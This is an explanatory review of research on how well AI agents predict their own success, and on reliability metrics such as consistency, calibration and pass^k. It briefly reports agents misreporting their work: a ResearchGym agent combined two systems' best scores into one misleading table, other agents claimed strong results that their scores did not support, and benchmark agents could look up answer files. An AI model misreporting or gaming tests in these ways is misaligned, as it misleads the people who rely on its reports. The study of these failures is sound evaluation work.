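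Forecasts mostly fell during the work, most of all for Claude, but these drops did little to predict the outcome. Claude's confidence fell more on average in runs that succeeded (0.46) than in runs that failed (0.38). Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though with 22 successes that could be noise. Once the work was finished, the average forecast rose again, from 17% to 61% for Claude. Part of this rise is probably due to the prompts, because the agent was told to look for signs of confusion during the work but not in the ordinary review.

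### Asking for bugs first

The bug-finding prompt gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the methods used before or after the agent attempted a task. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But when a model is this overconfident, anything that lowers its forecasts will reduce ECE, even a prompt that adds no information. To test whether the prompt also helped distinguish success from failure, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the forecasts fell on tasks where the agent had succeeded and tasks where it had failed.

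| Average fall in forecast | Successful work | Failed work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

For GPT-5.2 Codex, the prompt only lowered all the forecasts. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews calibrated them better, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01. This low ECE is weak evidence of forecasting skill because the reviews barely separated good work from bad. The scaling would have had to move most forecasts close to 35%, much like a constant forecast.

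For Gemini and Claude, the forecasts fell more for failed work than for successful work, so the search for bugs may have turned up real evidence. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change that added an identifier to a library catalogue's search. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of the results and gave the change a 25% chance, and the change failed. Across all the tasks, though, neither model's difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). The bug-finding review also cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

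The researchers also used 25 tasks to test whether models favour their own work. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. GPT had the higher success rate, so its preference for its own changes may not be favouritism. A second opinion from another company's model may not help much. In forecasts made before attempting the tasks, all three models were on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

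Faults in the benchmark could account for some of the overconfidence. In an article quoted on programmer Simon Willison's weblog, OpenAI has since estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. If 30 of the 100 tasks rejected every solution, and the models' work on them was as good as on the other 70, the true success rates would be 50%, 31% and 39%, still 22 to 46 points below the forecasts from ordinary reviews. Broken tasks would distort the AUROC figures more, because marking correct work as a failure pushes a good forecaster's score toward that of random guessing.

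Newer models do much better on this benchmark. Willison also quotes OpenAI's figures of 80% for Claude Fable 5 and 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As on Humanity's Last Exam, the gap between confidence and success could shrink just because models succeed more often.

### Deciding which tasks to take

A forecast made before starting a task is most useful when failure has serious consequences. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. They switched reasoning off, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its forecast. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Stronger Claude models were steadily less overconfident, but the other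 two families showed no such trend.

The researchers then offered the models a series of nine paid contracts, each for one coding task. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. The model could decline any contract, and it saw the results of those it had accepted. The tasks were chosen so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one, which makes the expected profit per contract

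½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted).

Accepting every task earns nothing on average, and so does declining tasks at random. A model that correctly predicted which tasks it would solve would average $0.50.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts, and its profit stayed close to zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not improve. It could already rank the tasks to some extent at the start, but it couldn't profit from that ranking while it accepted almost all of them. A model that accepts 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the others, for example, makes $0.15 per contract.

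Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated forecasts. This is a fairly weak claim because the researchers estimated each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions. Still, it suggests that the models' stated confidence was connected to their choices, and it fits the finding that a cautious acceptance rule can compensate for some overconfidence.

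Their last experiment used longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an earlier set of software problems. Ten models, each allowed up to 70 tool calls per task, gave a new forecast after every call. All were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved the AUROC. It then rose gradually on the tasks they were failing too, and the AUROC dropped below its starting value. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

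By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell as the work went on in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. The two studies used different models, tasks and forecasters. In one study the working agent judged its own progress, while in the other a fresh agent read part of a run with a prompt about signs of trouble. Whether an agent's confidence rises or falls during a task may therefore depend as much on the procedure as on the model.

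### Signals other than a stated forecast

Testers can also apply token confidence and sampling agreement to whole runs. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared these with self-assessment for five models on 478 tool-use tasks, mostly in simulated customer service. Token confidence was erratic. The probability of the agent's first action had an AUROC of 0.69 for one model and set of tasks but 0.23 for another, where higher confidence went with failure. Among the methods that needed little compute, asking the model to assess its own finished run worked best in most settings, a better result than one would expect from the coding reviews.

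Sampling agreement was often the best signal overall. The researchers ran each task three more times, and in one version a second model judged whether the runs had reached the same outcome. This is much more expensive for an agent than for a trivia question. For tasks such as cancelling a customer's booking, a company would also need a copy of the system, because it can't repeat the action on the real one. No method worked well for every model and every kind of task, and the intervals around the AUROC were wide, typically about 0.10 on either side.

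Another approach is to read the agent's internal activations. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested this on three open coding models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models worked on shell commands, database queries and Python programs, with up to ten turns per task. The researchers took the activations at the end of each action, averaged them over the run, compressed the result to 64 numbers and fitted a linear probe to predict success.

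The probe's AUROC averaged 0.76 over the nine combinations of model and task type, compared with 0.55 for token confidence and 0.70 for an existing method that tracks how token confidence changes over a run. The probe beat the existing method in eight of the nine combinations. Token confidence sometimes had the lowest ECE, but only because its recalibrated scores hardly varied. It had an ECE of 0.002 and an AUROC of 0.52 for one model's Python programs.

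These are clear gains for small models, but the probe was trained on only one run per task. Like the probes for single questions, it may mostly detect hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong. Comparing it with a probe fitted only to the task description would help settle this. The method also requires labelled runs for training and access to the model's activations.

### Training on the final outcome

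*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* addresses the difference between hard tasks and bad runs. It trains an agent to state its confidence at every step and uses a Brier reward to score each stated confidence against the final outcome of the run. The reward does not depend on whether the step itself was right, which is often impossible to judge when many routes lead to the goal.

In a first set of experiments, a Qwen agent with 7 billion parameters learned from recorded runs in three text environments: ALFWorld, TextWorld (an adventure game) and WebShop (a simulated shop). The table gives the AUROC over all steps.

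| Forecast | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and reply length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, with the effect of step number and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Training helped in all three environments, but in two of them a formula that used only the step number and the length of the reply did better than the trained agent. The last row is more encouraging. After removing what these two factors explain, the trained agent's confidence still carried information, while the untrained agent's confidence was close to chance.

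When the agent instead trained by acting in ALFWorld, it attempted each task several times, so good and bad runs of the same task could be compared. The AUROC for this comparison did not reliably improve, going from 0.61 before training to between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, depending on the reward. Training did help the agent tell tasks apart, and do so earlier in a run. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent gave exactly 50% at the first step every time. Training raised the first-step AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

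Users could therefore use the trained confidence to help decide which tasks to pass to a person, but not when to abandon an attempt and start again. The results were more promising on TextWorld, where the AUROC for runs of the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, though the gain disappeared over the whole run. All these results come from a small agent that failed most of its tasks. A larger version with 14 billion parameters showed a similar but less certain improvement.

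### Optimism in research work

In the coding studies, automated tests could show that a confident agent was wrong. Research tasks often have no such test, so a user may have to rely mostly on the agent's account of its results. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built a benchmark from five machine-learning papers published in 2025. They removed each paper's new method, kept the data, scoring programs and older methods, and asked agents to improve on the older methods. An agent based on GPT-5 beat the strongest older method in one of 15 runs and completed about a quarter of the smaller tasks that made up each project.

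In the records, agents repeatedly expressed confidence that the results did not support. In one run, the agent was trying to improve how a simulated robot learns from stored experience. It wrote "Returns should improve substantially" when its score was near zero, and later described its system as in a strong state when its average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the older method. The agent made these statements after changing code or starting a job, before there was any result. The component meant to generate new training data had produced nothing at any checkpoint.

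Evidence of failure did not always change the agent's view. In another run, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 was monitoring a training job that had crashed, and the job's log had stopped at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked the log at least six times that evening and remarked that the time had not changed, but decided that the output was probably just delayed.

In a different run, the same kind of agent produced a misleading final table. The agent had tested two versions of an image-search system. One scored 79% at finding text for an image and 0.1% at finding an image for a text, and the other did the reverse. The agent reported the two good scores together, as if one system had achieved both. Garikaparthi and colleagues caught this when they checked the work, and they discarded the result.

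These cases show what overconfidence looks like in a long task, but not how common it is. The agents gave no probabilities, and the researchers chose the examples after reading the records. An agent might make equally optimistic remarks in a run that succeeds, so researchers would need to count such remarks in both successful and failed runs to find out whether they help predict success.

Newer models may have the same tendency. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Models had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best effort achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The article's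 subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", warns about what AI says of its own work.

The test covers only one technique so far, which is too little to estimate how often agents overstate their research results. But Epoch AI already had the human result to compare the models' methods against. Someone who asks an agent for a new result has no such result to compare against, and would have to rerun the experiments to find out how much of the report to believe.

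## Which properties of dependable behaviour benchmarks measure and omit

Suppose an airline tests two customer-service agents on ten kinds of request, with five runs of each. Both agents succeed in 40 of the 50 runs. The first always succeeds on eight kinds and always fails on the other two, group bookings and tickets bought with vouchers, leaving the booking unchanged. The second succeeds in four out of five runs on every kind, and in two of its ten failures it cancels the wrong customer's flight.

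Suppose two AI agents each handle 80% of an airline's customer requests correctly. The first fails on group bookings and vouchers, while the second fails unpredictably on requests of every kind. A benchmark that reports only accuracy gives both agents the same score. But the airline could send group bookings and vouchers to its staff and let the first agent handle everything else. No such rule would help with the second agent, because any request could go wrong.

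Real agents with equal accuracy also fail in different ways. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested agents on CORE-Bench, where the task is to rerun the code of published research and report a result. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), CORE-Agent and OpenCode. Both versions solved 32 of 39 tasks, but only one task defeated both. Across the three models they compared, agents using CORE-Agent failed most often by reporting the wrong quantity, while those using OpenCode mostly ran out of time or could not install the software they needed. Each version ran only once, so some of the difference may be variation that would also appear between two runs of the same agent.

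### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University proposed a set of metrics for what accuracy leaves out. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes, and found four recurring concerns. These are their evaluated dimensions, the properties to which their tests give a score:

- consistency, whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions
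- robustness, whether it keeps working when the conditions change
- predictability, whether its confidence indicates when it will succeed
- safety, how often it breaks rules and how much harm this could do

Twelve metrics cover the four dimensions. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Consistency has four metrics. The first, outcome consistency, is calculated from the share p of successful runs on each task and averaged over tasks:

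outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first airline agent scores 1, and the second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

Two more metrics compare the actions an agent takes in different runs. One compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other compares their order by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose an agent looks up an order, checks the stock, charges the card and confirms, but in another run charges the card before checking the stock. The frequency metric is 1 because both runs contain the same actions. The order metric is 0.5 because two edits are needed for four steps. The order matters if something interrupts the agent just after it charges the card, because in the second run it won't have checked the stock. The fourth metric, resource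 consistency, falls as cost, time and other resources vary more between runs.

Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with ordinary accuracy:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, capped at 1

Its three metrics measure the effects of different changes: faults in the agent's tools, new data formats and field names, and reworded instructions. Predictability also has three metrics: AUROC, 1 minus the expected calibration error (ECE), and 1 minus the Brier score.

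Safety has two. Compliance is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule. Harm severity looks only at tasks with a violation and takes the worst one in each, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The metric is 1 minus the average weight. Together they give

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations).

According to Princeton University's *Methodology* page, overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Only the Brier score counts towards predictability, because it already reflects calibration and discrimination.

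Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because a high average could hide rare but severe failures. For example, if cancelling the wrong flight has high severity, the second airline agent's safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 1 = 0.96, compared with 1 for the first. That difference would lower the second agent's reliability by only 0.01 in an average of four dimensions.

The safety score is itself an average, so it has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent that deletes a customer's records in one task out of 100 scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a low-severity violation in four tasks out of 100. A company worried about deletions would need the number of high-severity violations, which the combined score doesn't give.

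### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark in which agents answer questions by browsing the web, reading files and running code. They also used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the models to choose the most probable token at each step, which removes the main source of random variation, but small numerical differences on the companies' servers can still change an answer. GPT-4o wrote five casual rewordings of each task, and the testing software introduced faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the record of the run and judged its safety.

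The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averaged over the two benchmarks, and the scores for GPT-5.5.

| Dimension | Metric | Range | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | 0.55–0.87 | 0.71 |
| | Mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 | 0.79 |
| | Order of actions | 0.58–0.78 | 0.67 |
| | Resources | 0.68–0.81 | 0.72 |
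| Robustness | Tool faults | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Changed formats | 0.82–1.00 | 0.94 |
| | Reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 | 0.95 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | 0.89 |
| | Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.54–0.75 | 0.74 |
| | Brier | 0.43–0.84 | 0.82 |
| Safety | Compliance | 0.67–0.99 | 0.96 |
| | Harm severity | 0.39–0.88 | 0.45 |

Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low for all models. The scores are easier to judge as the rate at which one run of a task succeeds and another run of the same task fails. With five runs per task, a score of 0.87 corresponds to a rate of about 8%. The rate is 18% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for the lowest-scoring agent.

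These figures are higher than those in the first version of the study. Its formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed, so four successes out of five scored no better than an even split. *New Paper*, the researchers' summary of that version, put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. The researchers have since corrected the formula and added newer models.

All 15 agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. The researchers suggest that current agents choose tools more consistently than they plan.

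Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. The most accurate agent overall, which succeeded on 80% of tasks, had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance.

The agents coped well with tool faults, but the test was probably milder than the 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the successive retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding. The agent would then see a fault in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

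Rewording caused larger losses for most agents, and the losses varied widely between models. Some rewordings may have changed the difficulty as well as the phrasing. For example, one sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one rewording asks about Paris directly, which removes two steps. Because the score is capped at 1, easier versions can hide a loss on other versions but can't raise the score above that of an unaffected agent.

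Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds, and the paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity. But GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.45 means its violations had an average severity weight of 0.55, slightly worse than medium. That average covers only the tasks on which it broke a rule, about 4% of the total, so a few cases could change it a lot.

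Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. However, how the two trends compare depends on how much room each score has to rise. An agent with a robustness score of 0.95 can gain at most 0.05, while one with 30% accuracy can gain 70 percentage points. A small rise in the reliability score could therefore reflect a large reduction in the remaining problems.

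### Whether the metrics are independent of accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe the four dimensions as independent of raw capability and the twelve metrics as independent of accuracy, but two of the most important metrics can't be strictly independent of accuracy.

The first is outcome consistency. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with overall accuracy a must score at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. An agent that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong must therefore be consistent. On the tracker, the agent with 17% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for one with 50% accuracy. This may partly explain why smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, a finding the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to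 solve a task.

Agents with the same accuracy can still have different scores. At 80% accuracy, scores can range from a minimum of 0.36 to 1, and the two airline agents are at opposite ends of that range. Comparing an agent's score with the minimum for its accuracy would separate the two properties better than using the score alone.

The second is the Brier score, which depends partly on accuracy, as its decomposition showed. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. One that always states its own success rate, a, scores 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.76 at 60% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, even though its confidence never distinguishes success from failure. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a predictability of 0.84 on the benchmark where the model's accuracy was 79.5%. Stating 79.5% every time would have produced the same score.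 On the other benchmark, where its accuracy was 62.8%, the model scored 0.80, slightly above the 0.77 for a constant forecast.

Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with predictability, 0.43 with outcome consistency and 0.31 with robustness. Its correlation with overall reliability is 0.92, largely because predictability varies much more between agents than the other two parts of the average. The overall reliability score therefore adds little to a ranking by accuracy.

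The separate metrics add more. Three agents on the tracker have almost the same accuracy and overall reliability:

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Order of actions | Discrimination | Harm severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

The third agent's violations were the least severe, but its confidence was the least useful and its order of actions varied the most. One of the benchmarks has only 26 tasks, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even so, a company choosing among the three agents would learn more from the last three columns than from the first two.

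Nadgir and colleagues provide a further test, using agents with near-maximum accuracy. They ran five OpenAI models five more times each on CORE-Bench and applied four of the Princeton metrics. More accurate agents were also more consistent. The average success rate was 93%, so outcome consistency could hardly have been low.

The agents' high accuracy did not make them predictable. Their stated confidence averaged only 32.1%, about 60 points below their success rate, whereas the coding agents described earlier were overconfident. Confidence fell as an agent made more failed commands, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to success. None of the five agents had confidence that was clearly better than chance at ranking successes above failures. There were so few failures that the evidence on ranking is weak, but the evidence of underconfidence is stronger. An agent that always stated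 32% and succeeded 93% of the time would have a predictability score of about 0.56, lower than the 0.75 it would get by always stating 50%.

### Two objections

Reliability needs separate measurement as long as models make mistakes, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept that separate measurement would be unnecessary for a model that is always right, since such a model would be consistent and could truthfully claim certainty every time. But they argue that current agents are far from always right on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep introducing harder benchmarks.

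This reply is strongest for predictability and robustness. The CORE-Bench agents were right 93% of the time and still could not indicate their own failures. High accuracy under one wording also doesn't guarantee high accuracy under another. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction in a news-sorting task away from the question, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, fell from 75% to 28%. Across ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, size did not predict how much accuracy varied between prompts. The reply is weaker for outcome consistency, because consistency has to improve as accuracy approaches 100%.

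The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. Someone using an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time, and an agent that varies its approach may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid agent. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can change the weight of a dimension, leave it out or use it only for diagnosis. They would exclude consistency of actions, for example, where flexibility is useful.

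That is a sensible answer, but it is also a reason not to use one overall reliability score for every purpose. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for testing agents in finance, adopts the Princeton measures without combining them. Testers would set a minimum acceptable result for each measure before the runs begin, so a good score on one could not make up for a bad score on another.

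### What a widely used index scores

Developers and users currently compare models with tools such as the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which combines nine evaluations. Most of the index measures whether a model gives the right answer or completes the task. Five of the evaluations, with 55% of the weight, run each task three or five times. Repetition makes the average more precise, but none of the nine evaluations scores a model on how well its runs agree.

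The index also covers some other aspects of dependable behaviour. AutomationBench-AA, in which agents operate office software, gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a safety rule. This discourages dangerous shortcuts, but an agent that breaks a rule, for example by deleting the wrong file, gets the same zero as one that does nothing. In the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, failing any essential check also reduces the score to zero. Only the 5% of the index for avoiding hallucination on AA-Omniscience directly rewards a model for declining to answer when it would otherwise be wrong.

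The table shows which properties the index scores and gives examples of other tests that measure them.

| Property | Intelligence Index v5.0 | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or task success | Most of the score | Nearly all benchmarks |
| Same outcome in every run | Not scored, though five evaluations repeat tasks | Princeton University's tracker; Nadgir and colleagues |
| Same actions in every run | Not scored | Princeton's tracker |
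| Steady use of resources | Not scored | Princeton's tracker; Nadgir and colleagues |
| Robustness to rewording | Not scored | Princeton's tracker; Karmakar and Chatterjee |
| Robustness to tool faults | Not scored | Princeton's tracker |
| Calibration of stated confidence | Not scored | Humanity's Last Exam; ConfidenceBench |
| Discrimination | Not scored | Princeton's tracker; Nadgir and colleagues |
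| Declining instead of answering wrongly | 5% of the index | AA-Omniscience |
| Rule violations | No credit for the task in AutomationBench-AA (5% of the index) | Princeton's tracker; agent-safety benchmarks |
| Severity of harm | Not scored | Princeton's tracker |

Artificial Analysis presents the index as a measure of intelligence, so these omissions are not mistakes. They matter when a buyer treats the ranking as evidence that an agent can work unattended.

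Model developers' own reports have similar gaps. Karmakar and Chatterjee note that reports on small open models mostly give accuracy under a single prompt, along with instruction-following, safety and efficiency. These reports rarely include calibration or robustness to different prompts for the same models and questions. HELM, an evaluation framework from 2023, already covered both properties.

### Separate tests of safety

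Safety has many benchmarks, but they cover some risks much better than others. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 that test how agents behave. Most focus on outside threats, such as a user who asks for something harmful or a web page with hidden instructions for the agent. Fewer look at risks that arise from the agent itself. One that does is ToolEmu, which tests for harm during ordinary tasks. Even the safest agent in that test had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time. The review found that effectively none of the 40 benchmarks is dedicated to robustness.

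Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.10, no better than chance. They warn that the choice of benchmark can lead to contradictory conclusions about which model is safer. The rankings can differ without any benchmark being wrong, because the four cover three kinds of risk, and a model that refuses harmful requests may still be easy to mislead with a hidden instruction. A good result on one safety benchmark is therefore poor evidence of safety in general.

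### Whether a score measures what its name says

A benchmark can give a score for "reasoning" or "robustness" without measuring that property well. Construct validity is how far a score supports a claim about the property it is meant to represent. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of construct validity in which 29 experts assessed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences.

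About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% used at least some material because it was easy to obtain. The review gives the example of a no-calculator mathematics exam, which uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

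Exact matching with a reference answer was at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of the benchmarks and the only method in 40.7%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. For the rest, readers could not tell from the reported analysis whether a small lead was due to chance.

The reviewers' judgements were partly subjective. When two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, before most current agent benchmarks.

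*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, with expert checks, to analyse 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks. The review looked for realistic tasks that fit together into whole processes, relevance to government work, and measures of cost and fairness. No benchmark met all the criteria, which is not very surprising because few aim to represent government work. The shortage of measures beyond success rate matters more to other users, who also need to know what an agent costs and whether it treats similar people alike.

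Repeating a test does not fix a validity problem. Rabanser and colleagues checked their GAIA software and found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers or find copies of the benchmark online. An agent that looked up the answer every time would get credit for consistency as well as accuracy. The researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites that host the benchmark.

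Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a statement of the conditions the claim covers, and evidence for the exact system in use. They count a correct answer as a failure if it was reached through unsound reasoning, and they count stopping to ask for help as a success when the evidence is incomplete. An ordinary accuracy score would count the first as a success and the second as a failure.

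Rabanser and colleagues agree that their metrics fall short of this standard. There is no agreed definition of failure for agents and no fixed list of the situations they will meet, so the researchers present the metrics as a practical starting point. The metrics also leave out deliberate attacks, how much of the time a service is available, and how easy it is to repair.

Published results often lack basic details of how the testers ran the system. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 213 results for GPT-5 from 19 organisations and found that 95% did not give both the sampling temperature, which controls how much answers vary, and the limit on output length. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) examined eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks. None reported what it cost to run the agents, and none described the test software and environment completely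 enough to meet the audit's standard. Without those details, a researcher who gets a different result can't tell whether the system is inconsistent or the test has changed.

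## Repeated success and how much testing demonstrates reliability

A company that puts an agent to work will give it the same kinds of task again and again, so it needs to know how often the agent succeeds every time. Average accuracy doesn't answer this. A system with 90% accuracy may have a 90% chance of success on every task, or it may always solve nine tasks in ten and never solve the tenth. Testers can separate these cases by running each task several times and calculating two measures. If p is the chance of success on one task,

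pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average over tasks of p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal ordinary accuracy.

| System with 90% accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 99.99% | 66% |
| Always solves nine tasks in ten | 90% | 90% |

These two systems are the extremes. For any system with accuracy a, pass^k lies between a^k and a. A value close to a means that the system fails the same tasks on nearly every run, while a value close to a^k means that any task could fail on any run.

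Pass@k suits work such as programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works. It is a poor guide to customer service, where a wrong first attempt may already have cancelled someone's order. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for this kind of work. To estimate it from n runs of a task with c successes, they take the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

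pass^k for one task = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33. Raising the observed rate of 5/6 to the fourth power would give 0.48, and that shortcut is too generous on average.

In 2024, an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts on τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. The customer's request was the same in every run, and only the wording of the conversation changed. If the agent had had a 61% chance of success on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time. An agent scores well on pass^k only by succeeding repeatedly, whereas it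 can also score well on the Princeton metric for outcome consistency by failing a task every time.

Newer agents show the same pattern when each task is repeated more times. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. Software checked the final records and failed any run that left out a required change or made an extra one. Pass^20 is the share of tasks that a model solved all 20 times. The last column is calculated from the other two.

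| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Success rate on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

Kimi-K3 is nine points behind Claude Opus 5 on single attempts but 30 behind on pass^20. A company that could recognise the kinds of task Claude always solved could give it nearly half of this work with some confidence. The company could hardly do the same with Qwen, which solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

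Running each task once can't show whether an agent succeeds every time or only sometimes. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 of 87 tasks had at least one success over repeated runs, but only 12 had a success in every run. When the researchers repeated recorded successes, the scores tended to fall, and when they repeated recorded failures, the scores tended to rise, as expected if luck affected the first result. These changes almost cancelled out in the average. A single run of many tasks can therefore give a fair estimate of accuracy but a misleading list of the tasks an agent can do.

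### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, published by Google DeepMind in November 2026, applies pass^k to questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original, called the seed, and three variants that require the same reasoning but change details such as names, clause order or picture layout. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs, and the task is to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, without tools.

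The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. The researchers estimate pass^4 for each prompt from its six answers, multiply the four results to get the family's score, and average over the 136 families. The score is very sensitive to errors. If a model gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right, the prompt with the error has a pass^4 of 0.33, and so does the family.

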